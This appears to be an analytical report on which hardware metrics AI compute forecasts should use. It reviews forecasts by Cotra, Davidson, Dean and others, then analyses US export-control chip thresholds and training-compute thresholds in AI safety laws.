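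OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their compute this quickly partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. The big cloud companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year, much more slowly than the two developers' compute bills.

Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development. Downing reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If Anthropic split its R&D compute the same way in 2025, all its final training runs together cost less than about $2 billion, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion.

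## Which metric AI forecasts should use

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from how much computing developers will have, so they need an assumption about hardware. Most forecasters use computing per dollar rather than transistor density or cost per transistor. That is the right choice as long as money limits developers, but improvements in computing per dollar matter less the faster budgets grow. If computing per dollar stopped improving, developers would reach the level of computing forecast for 2030 little more than a year late if spending on training kept growing 3.5-fold a year, but almost four years late if it grew only 1.5-fold a year.

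### What the main forecasts assume

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra used the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra then asked when a developer could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats computing as a key bottleneck to progress.

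Cotra's metric is FLOP per dollar. It starts at 4 × 10^17 in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years (32% growth a year), up to 10^24. Spending on the most expensive training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of a leading economy.

Cotra's starting values have held up well. Their product gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. An installed H100 delivers about twice as much computing per dollar as Cotra assumed, but Grok 4 probably cost less than $1 billion.

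Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar looks too high, because the cost of electricity alone would limit computing to about 10^22, even with chips 200 times as efficient as an H100. This hardly affects Cotra's main result. At Cotra's rate, computing would reach 10^22 FLOP per dollar around 2061 and 10^24 around 2078, and the median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) builds on the same framework but makes hardware progress depend on research instead of assuming a single rate. Chips improve faster as AI automates more of that research. Davidson's central forecast was the early 2040s. In a later run with newer data, hardware improved about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation of the economy. Starting from today's 8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that improvement would reach about 8 × 10^21, just below the limit of 10^22.

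Cotra and Davidson came close in their forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for more than three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model forecasts human-level AI in 2030.

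*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute forecast for the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario AI 2027, is based on chip production instead of spending. Dean multiplied the growth in the total area of AI chips (1.65-fold a year) by the growth in performance per square millimetre (1.35-fold a year). On this forecast, the world's stock of AI computing would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean used dollars mainly to estimate the cost, with computing per dollar improving roughly 1.4-fold a year.

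This forecast depends directly on transistor density. Dean expected the move from TSMC's 5 nm generation to 3 nm to raise the performance of Nvidia's next chip 1.7-fold, but TSMC claims only 1.3 times the density for a typical chip. If performance rose only 1.3-fold, performance per square millimetre would grow 1.24-fold a year and the world's computing power about 2.05-fold.

Even so, the forecast has been too low so far. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while in Dean's table it slightly more than doubles, from 8.5 million H100-equivalents to 18 million. Dean also expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, about half of their actual capacity at the end of that year.

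In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged compute growth "mostly on pace" with the AI 2027 scenario, except possibly for the largest training runs. Their best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In the scenario, the leading developer finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, eight times the estimated compute for Grok 4.

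Pilz and colleagues extended the trends in AI supercomputers to June 2030, when the largest would have 2 million chips, perform 2 × 10^22 16-bit operations per second, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They projected performance and cost separately, but dividing the yearly growth in performance (2.5-fold) by the yearly growth in cost (1.9-fold) gives a 1.32-fold yearly growth in performance per dollar, which matches Cotra's rate for computing per dollar.

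Pilz and colleagues projected that a machine in June 2026 would equal 500,000 H100s, need 600 megawatts and cost $14 billion in hardware. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in mid-2026, the Anthropic–Amazon site in New Carlisle, equals about 700,000 H100s, has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. Pilz and colleagues put data centre buildings at about $10 billion per gigawatt, which leaves about $24 billion for hardware. Compared with the projection, performance was 40% higher, hardware cost about 70% higher and power about 80% higher. One site is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that computing got cheaper faster than they projected.

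The AI Futures Project's current model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), multiplies training compute by software efficiency. Growth in compute may slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. The model doesn't include AI speeding up hardware research. In most simulations, the majority of progress comes from software.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) moved the likely arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, to 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which by their calculation means that AI progresses 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at under 4%. The error in that forecast had little to do with hardware, and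 how fast computing gets cheaper hardly matters over such a short period. If computing stopped getting cheaper for a year, a developer whose spending grows 3.5-fold a year would make up the loss in about four months.

| Forecast | Hardware metric | Growth per year | Ceiling or slowdown | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | FLOP per dollar | 1.32× | 10^24 FLOP per dollar | 2025 value about half the actual one |
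| Davidson (2023) | FLOP per dollar | depends on research | – | close |
| Dean (2025) | performance per mm² × chip area | 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25× | chip output slows to 1.25× after 2027 | too low for 2025 |
| Pilz and colleagues (2025) | performance and cost of the largest supercomputer | 2.5× and 1.9× | power | performance, cost and power all higher by mid-2026 |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | training compute | slows over time | chips, investment, energy | underestimated the effect of AI on research |

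### Does the stall in transistor costs make them too fast?

Nostalgebraist, a blogger, objected that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. Critics of later forecasts argue that computing can't keep getting cheaper unless transistors do. They point to the stall in SRAM scaling and the high price of new nodes, and add that few technologies in development could make transistors much cheaper. EUV lithography took decades to reach production, so a successor that could help by the early 2030s should already be well advanced.

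AI forecasts should use computations per dollar rather than transistors per dollar, because smaller transistors are only one way to get more computation for the same money. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, mostly without a new process node. A forecaster who tied the price of computing to the price of transistors in 2023 would have missed that gain.

The reply identifies the right quantity but gives no reason to expect that quantity to keep growing at the same rate. Much of the recent growth came from one-off design gains, and the part that might repeat is closer to 11% a year. Cotra's ceiling is 2.5 million times the value for 2025. If better designs provide another factor of ten, the remaining factor of 250,000 would take almost 120 years at 11% a year, whereas Cotra's trend reaches the ceiling in 53 years. The objection, though weak against a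 forecast for 2030, is therefore strong against one for 2070.

Astral Codex Ten dismisses the objection for a different reason, arguing that human-level AI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, but Moore's law has arguably already broken down for cost per transistor.

When algorithms and spending grow quickly, a large error about hardware progress can have little effect on a forecast date. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in 22 years, by 2042. Without cheaper hardware, growth would be 2.7-fold a year (3.6 ÷ 1.32) and it would take 28 years. At the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year, it would take 12 years with hardware progress and 13 without.

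### A projection from 2026 to 2030

The same arithmetic works for the computing that a developer can buy:

growth by 2030 = (yearly growth in spending × yearly growth in computing per dollar)^4

The table combines five assumptions about hardware with three about spending.

| Computing per dollar | Fixed budget | Spending grows 1.5× a year | Spending grows 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, like cost per transistor, with no design gains | 1× | 5× | 150× |
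| 11% a year, the repeatable part | 1.5× | 8× | 230× |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 3.0× | 15× | 455× |
| 40% a year, like energy efficiency | 3.8× | 19× | 580× |
| 49% a year, the trend since 2023 | 4.9× | 25× | 740× |

In every column, the last row is 4.9 times the first, but the columns differ in how long a developer would take to make up a shortfall of that size by spending more. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, it takes ln 4.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 1.3 years. At 1.5-fold growth it takes 3.9 years, and with a fixed budget the developer never catches up. The choice of hardware metric therefore matters most once spending growth slows.

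*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects this to what AI can do. METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments that require compute, so the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Suppose the horizon doubles every six months while spending grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 49% a year. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the doubling time would rise to eight months. If spending grew only 1.5-fold a year instead, the doubling time would rise to a year, and if both changes happened, it would rise to two years. The model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without extra computing, so these delays are too long if AI is already doing so.

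Spending could hardly grow 3.5-fold a year until 2030. Grok 4's training run used up an estimated $600 million of hardware. Four years of such growth would multiply that by about 150, to $90 billion, even if spending hadn't grown since Grok 4. An eight-month run uses up about a fifth of the value of new hardware, so the developer would need more than $400 billion worth. Pilz and colleagues project half that much for the largest supercomputer of 2030.

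The industry is also growing more slowly than its leading developers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a little over 1.5-fold growth a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic, which had 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, keep growing twice as fast as the industry, they will have all of it by about mid-2028. Their spending growth will then have to fall to the industry's rate, unless the industry speeds up.

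A more realistic projection might therefore have spending grow 3.5-fold a year for two years, then 1.5-fold a year for two more. Spending would then rise 28-fold by 2030. Computing would also rise 28-fold if performance per dollar stayed flat, or 136-fold if it improved by 49% a year.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that funding growth will become unsustainable around 2029, unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. That estimate depends almost entirely on how fast hardware performance per dollar improves. With a budget fixed from 2029, the compute a developer can buy grows about 340-fold by 2050 if performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, 4,300-fold if it grows 49% a year, and 9-fold if it grows 11% a year.

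Forecasters nevertheless tend to treat this rate as known. Epoch AI's projection of how many large models developers will train varies investment between its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios but uses the same performance per dollar in all three. That is reasonable for a few years of fast spending growth, but a forecast that extends past 2030 should vary both investment and performance per dollar.

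### When money is not the limit

Computing per dollar only determines how much computing a developer gets if it can buy as much as it can pay for. More generally,

computing = the smallest of (budget × FLOP/s per dollar), (power × FLOP/s per watt) and (chips × FLOP/s per chip)

A company with $100 billion for hardware and 2 gigawatts of power could run only about $46 billion worth of hardware if it drew as much power per dollar as xAI's Colossus, which uses 43 watts per $1,000. The company couldn't spend the rest of its budget on more chips until it found more power, though it might pay extra for more efficient ones. If its power supply stayed fixed, its computing capacity would grow with energy efficiency, by 40% a year or 3.8-fold by 2030, however cheap chips became.

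A forecast in gigawatts must also allow for differences in chip efficiency. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at 11% measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 forecasts around 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026, with annual growth slowing to 1.25-fold. If that rate is also in gigawatts and chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, the amount of computing would still grow 1.75-fold a year.

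If factory capacity is the limit, computing grows with the number of chips produced and the performance of each, as in Dean's forecast. For chips of a given size, higher density then matters even if it doesn't make transistors cheaper. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's output at the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, so Dean expected packaging and memory to run short before wafers did. Manufacturers would double their packaging and HBM capacity each year, but chip output would grow only 1.65-fold a year because newer products are harder to make. After 2027, wafers would become the bottleneck and slow that growth to 1.25-fold.

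These limits make the 740-fold projection look implausible. In Dean's table, the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. Extending the table with slower growth in chip output and the same improvement in performance gives about 660 million at the end of 2030, a 16-fold increase in four years. If the largest run of 2026 takes 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as the fivefold trend implies, it needs about 0.5% of the world's computing for the year. A run 740 times as large would need over 20% in 2030, a larger share than OpenAI and Anthropic together used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

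A shortage of HBM would also affect forecasts, because newer chips use so much of it. The H100 performs about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, and the GB300 fewer than 9 trillion. If HBM were the only limit, putting the available memory in GB300s instead of H100s would lower the world's 16-bit computing capacity by about 30%. By Epoch AI's measure, which counts the GB300's 4-bit speed, capacity would rise by 5%. By either measure, capacity would grow roughly in line with memory output, and better processors would add little.

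Developers who rent chips should start their forecasts from the price per chip-hour. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026 even as new chips improved, so a forecast based on purchase prices would have wrongly predicted falling costs for anyone signing a new contract. Rents matter less over longer periods, because they can't stay far above the cost of owning chips once supply catches up. If rents were still 40% above the cost of owning in 2030, the 4.9-fold gain in the table would shrink to 3.5-fold.

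### What was scarce in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that chips and memory are in short supply. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle* says high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sold out through 2026 and possibly beyond. Europe 2031 says the supply chain for AI chips is close to its maximum capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, says in a November entry that demand for chips still exceeds supply.

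Growth in the world's AI computing capacity also seems to have slowed while demand was rising. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025, and 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI has measured, though these figures don't all use the same measure. Prices rose, so a shortage of buyers can't explain the slowdown.

The prices of parts are better evidence of which input is scarce than chip rents are. A rented chip comes with a powered building, so a shortage of either would raise the rent. TSMC, the memory makers and the companies that build Nvidia's servers all raised prices in 2026 or announced that they would. If power were the tightest limit, chips would be sitting in warehouses and their makers would struggle to charge more.

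Power has also grown faster than forecasters expected. In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues knew of no data centre campus above 1 gigawatt, and their trend didn't reach that size until 2027. The New Carlisle campus passed 1 gigawatt by mid-2026. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Individual companies may still lack power at the sites they want.

Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint by 2030, because a single site would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. This constraint mainly limits single sites. Nine gigawatts is only about 2% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for the world a year later, and developers can spread a training run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have.

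Lithography may be the next worldwide limit. Europe 2031 cites Dylan Patel's estimate that there will be about 700 EUV machines by 2031, and assumes they could produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI computing from 2026 to 2031. Phones and other products need some of that capacity. If AI gets half, the machines could produce chips for 390–430 gigawatts, only slightly more than the forecast.

Forecasts of the world's AI computing for 2027, and probably 2028, should therefore start from the output of chips and memory, multiplied by the performance of each chip. Performance per dollar becomes the better starting point again if supply catches up or budgets stop growing. Forecasts for a single developer also need its share of that output, which depends on how much it can pay.

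## Legal limits defined by chip properties

Legal limits on chip properties stay fixed until someone amends them, even if forecasters have switched to a better metric. The most important of these limits are in the export rules of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has required exporters to get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules now set limits on speed, speed per unit of area, transistor count and memory bandwidth, each for a different purpose.

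### The limit of 4,800

The main limit is a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 4,800, where TPP is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. Under the rules, a chip's TPP is the highest result from any number format, without sparsity. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit.

At first, the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia then sold versions of its chips in China that had slower connections but the same TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recounts that BIS learned of chips outside the rules that were nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 it dropped the condition about connections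 and added a second limit, on performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence. A data-centre chip also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A lower tier of controls covers some weaker data-centre chips. Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area used to calculate performance density.

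BIS added performance density because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. For example, a quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 4,000 on 204 mm², below the 4,800 limit, but four of them would match an H100. It would still need a licence because its performance density would be 19.4, the same as the H100's. The performance density limit of 5.92 is that of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 mm², close to the largest size a lithography tool can print. The second limit therefore corresponds to roughly the same level of technology as the first, whatever the size of the chip.

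Transistor density affects this limit directly:

performance density = transistors per mm² × TPP per transistor

If a company moves an unchanged design to a denser node, its performance density rises, even if the transistors are no cheaper.

A TPP of 4,800 represents the same amount of computing now as in 2022, but more and more ordinary products exceed it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale within days of the first rule, has a TPP of about 5,300. It came under the controls in 2023, when BIS dropped the condition about connections. The limit is now 8% of the TPP of Nvidia's GB300. BIS can leave the limit alone if it aims to deny China a certain amount of computing, but it would have to raise the limit as the best chips improve if it aims to keep China a fixed distance behind.

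### A number that a foundry can check

A laboratory can measure the TPP of a finished chip, but a foundry has to decide whether to make and ship a chip before it is packaged. The customer may describe the chip falsely. The foundry can't easily work out the chip's speed from the design file, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file. Another company may also put several dies into one package that exceeds the limit. BIS therefore wanted measures that foundries could verify. A foundry always knows which process node it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

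The first attempt, in 2023, was a warning sign that required foundries to look into an order before going ahead if the item contained more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and the warning sign gave foundries no guidance on those chips.

In January 2025, BIS replaced the warning sign with a presumption. It treats every logic chip from a "16/14 nm" or newer node, or with non-planar transistors, as an advanced AI chip for data centres unless the foundry or packaging company can rebut this. There are three ways to do so:

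- The chip's designer is on a list of approved companies, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, or has a provisional status called "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the number of transistors is below the limit.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies attests the same.

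The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The explanation published with the rule gives no figure for 2028. A low count only removes the presumption, so a chip whose TPP is actually above 4,800 still needs a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since changed who can use these routes. Until the end of 2026, "authorised" designers include those based in Taiwan and many allied countries, if the foundry reports on them. From 2027, a designer keeps this status for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from April to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to decide.

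A second change came in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. 이 (2026) reports in the Korean trade press, in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, that transistor counts no longer help designers based in these five countries, China, Russia or other countries of concern, or designers with a parent company there. These designers need approved or authorised status instead, so BIS in effect now judges them by who they are rather than by the count.

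### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. These chips are far below the limit, and the association considers them unlikely to be useful for AI training. The arithmetic supports this for single chips, since 10 billion transistors give a TPP of only about 2,900 even at the GB300's performance per transistor, the highest of any chip discussed here. The association offered to exclude from the exemption chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as direct links between dies, which would address the risk that someone combines many small dies.

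It also described a timing problem. For some customers, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it can ship the wafer to that company. The package isn't finished at that point, so the packaging company can only vouch for the planned design. This weakens the main argument for the transistor count, which BIS chose as something companies could verify.

Another request concerned dummy transistors, which do no computing and are there only to help the factory process the chip evenly. The association wanted BIS to leave them out of the count. The rule's definition seems to make that unnecessary, because nobody counts actual transistors:

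legal transistor count = transistor density of the node × die area

A transistor count calculated as die area times the process's peak density is easy to check, but it overstates the number in most chips. At N5's peak density of 138 million transistors per mm², the H100 would count as having 112 billion transistors instead of 80 billion. The result also depends on which published density figure the foundry uses.

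### How a transistor limit goes out of date

A transistor count can stand in for performance only if each transistor contributes about the same amount. The table shows how many actual transistors each of five Nvidia chip designs would need to reach a TPP of 4,800.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | Billions of transistors for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
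| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 299 | 20 | 246 |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 4,992 | 92 | 52 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 15,800 | 198 | 24 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 36,000 | 173 | 28 |
| GB300 (2025), at 8 bits | 208 | 40,000 | 192 | 25 |
| GB300 (2025), at 4 bits | 208 | 60,000 | 288 | 17 |

The warning sign of 50 billion transistors closely matches the A100. But it was already out of date when BIS introduced it, because the H100 had been on sale for about a year. A chip with 50 billion transistors, used as efficiently as the H100's, would have a TPP of 9,900, twice the limit.

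The limit of 30 billion was reasonable when BIS set it, given the legal definition of transistor count, although without that definition it also looks too high for the H100's design. With the N5 density above, the H100 has a TPP of 141 per billion *legal* transistors, so a similar chip with a legal count of 30 billion would have a TPP of about 4,200, slightly below 4,800.

The planned increases are harder to justify as a way of tracking performance. An increase from 30 billion transistors in 2025 to 40 billion in 2029 is growth of 7.5% a year, almost exactly the rate at which the density of a typical TSMC chip has grown since N5. BIS may have wanted to leave room for ordinary processors as they gain transistors at each node, which would explain why chips with HBM get no increase. But since the legal count is density times area, a limit that rises with density keeps the permitted die area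 constant while the performance of that area still grows.

From the P100 to the GB300, TPP per transistor grew by 35% a year, mainly because of matrix units and shorter number formats. If that growth continued, a transistor limit that rose by 7.5% a year would allow 45% more performance each year (1.35 × 1.075), or more than four times as much after four years. To keep the allowed performance constant, BIS would have to lower the transistor limit by 26% a year, from 30 billion to about 9 billion after four years.

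I doubt the drift will be this fast. At 8 bits, TPP per transistor has hardly changed since the H100. The whole increase since then comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and there is little room for shorter formats. But matrix units made the H100's TPP per transistor more than double the A100's within two years, and no schedule set in advance could have allowed for that. A better rule would tie the count to the highest TPP per transistor of any chip on sale and update the count with each new generation.

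### Memory bandwidth and sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. These chips still need a licence, which BIS can refuse. The policy covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. The November rule's summary lists no change to either limit.

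BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and the limits seem to have been drawn around them.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The rule includes no explanation for its limit on memory bandwidth. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, says the two limits together are meant to approximate a chip's value for training advanced AI. According to the analysis, faster memory lets developers train larger models, use their chips more efficiently and build types of models that need a lot of memory traffic.

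TPP is an even poorer measure of how well a chip runs models. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 can generate text up to 1.9 times as fast, so a limit on TPP alone can't distinguish them. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is only 15% of the H100's, but it reads memory at 4,000 GB per second, faster than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth.

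The bandwidth limit makes no difference for the chips in the table, since the B200 exceeds both limits. It would matter for a future chip with moderate speed and very fast memory. BIS has defined bandwidth broadly enough to cover unusual designs. It counts all traffic between the processor and its DRAM, whether or not the memory is in the same package, unless that traffic already counts as traffic between chips.

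The performance of finished chips is also fairly easy to verify. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the TPP and memory bandwidth. The other conditions are harder to check. For example, exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. IAPS argues that BIS can't verify such statements without access to foundries' order books.

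Chip metrics have spread from export law into tax law. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the US raised chip tariffs at the same time as it revised its export policy, using the same performance thresholds. According to IAPS, the tariff is 25% and the announcement covers only the H200 and MI325X. Chips made abroad must enter the United States for the laboratory tests before they go to China, so the tariff works like an export fee.

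### From single chips to fleets

A limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many chips a buyer can have, and training a large model takes thousands. Two of the newer rules therefore limit totals.

The January 2026 policy caps sales to China at 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product that the seller has shipped to American customers. For a single product, this amounts to a limit on the number of chips. The cap rises as American customers buy more and never falls. IAPS estimates that it allowed about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent at first and would grow by 150,000 a quarter until Americans moved on to newer chips. Measured by TPP, 900,000 H200s equal about half the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

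The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't have imported. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes data centres linked to share work. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, and commercial recommender systems, like those of online shops, are exempt.

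Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which cost around $40 million installed. At 40% utilisation, they would take a little over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The same total is exactly 200 GB300s, which fill less than three racks. A fleet limit makes it easier to judge whether a given number of chips is significant than a limit per chip does. For example, the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to exempt prototypes in batches of up to 600 dies, on the grounds that so few chips can't support AI applications. Even if every die reached a TPP of 4,800, the batch would total 2.9 million, less than a quarter of the 12 million that BIS now considers significant.

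Analysts usually express chip fleets in H100-equivalents, and there is a good case for using the unit in law too. It lets a regulator add up chips of different makes and generations, and "760 H100-equivalents" is easier to picture than "12 million TPP". If the conversion uses TPP, a limit has the same legal effect in either unit, because the number of H100-equivalents is the TPP divided by 15,800. The advantage of H100-equivalents is that a regulator could later choose a conversion that also reflects memory.

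But the choice of conversion matters. A GB300 equals 3.8 H100s by its highest TPP, 2.5 by its 8-bit speed, and about 25 for running agents on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. This already affects the policy debate. IAPS cites an estimate that China can make 60,000–160,000 "Blackwell-equivalents" a year, or 227,400–606,400 "Hopper-equivalents" (Hopper is the generation of the H100 and H200). The conversion factor is 3.79, which matches the GB300's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the same production would be about 150,000–400,000 Hopper-equivalents. IAPS equates 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese production, but its own range implies 1.5 to 4 years, or about 2 to 6 with the 8-bit conversion. A law that uses H100-equivalents should include a fixed conversion table that specifies the number format and type of work.

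### Choosing a property to limit

| Property | Who can check it | Closeness to AI use | How the limit ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | foundry, immediately | low, since phone chips use the same nodes | covers more ordinary chips every year |
| Transistor count | foundry and packaging company | low to moderate | allows more performance as designs improve |
| TPP | laboratory, on a finished chip | good for training, poor for generating text | same meaning, but covers more ordinary chips |
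| Performance density | laboratory, plus the die area | indirect, stops substitution by small chips | newer nodes push more designs over it |
| Memory bandwidth | laboratory, on a finished chip | good for generating text | like TPP, but more slowly |
| Total TPP or H100-equivalents | data centre operator, from its records | closest to what a user can do | needs raising if the aim is to limit only large users |

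The chip properties that are easiest to check early are the least closely related to a chip's usefulness for AI, which is a reason to check different properties at different stages. A transistor count makes sense as a first filter at the foundry, where nobody can measure performance yet, as long as the final decision is based on the finished chip's TPP and memory bandwidth. In a data centre, the chips' combined computing power matters more than the properties of any one chip, but BIS depends on operators to report honestly who uses how much of it.

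The faster a property grows, the more often its limit needs revising. From the P100 to the GB300, TPP grew by about 80% a year and memory bandwidth by 30%. If these rates continued and BIS wanted to keep both limits for China at the same fraction of Nvidia's best chip, after two years it would have to raise the TPP limit from 21,000 to about 68,000 and the bandwidth limit from 6,500 to about 11,000 GB per second. When BIS tightened the rules in 2023, updates were expected at least once a year, according to press reports cited in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS has amended the rules almost every year, but mostly by adding new conditions, and the figure of 4,800 has not changed since 2022.

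## Legal limits defined by training compute or money

Export rules limit chips, but the main AI safety laws apply to the models trained on those chips. Regulators can't test a model before it exists, so these laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold applies to smaller and smaller developers. A fixed dollar limit has the opposite problem, because developers can do larger training runs each year without exceeding it.

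### The thresholds in five laws

| Law | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | – | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | – | enforceable for the largest models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations | training cost above $100 million | vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million for the full duties | in force since January 2026 |
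| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million | takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Penalties available since 2 August 2026 include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and withdrawal of the model from the market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

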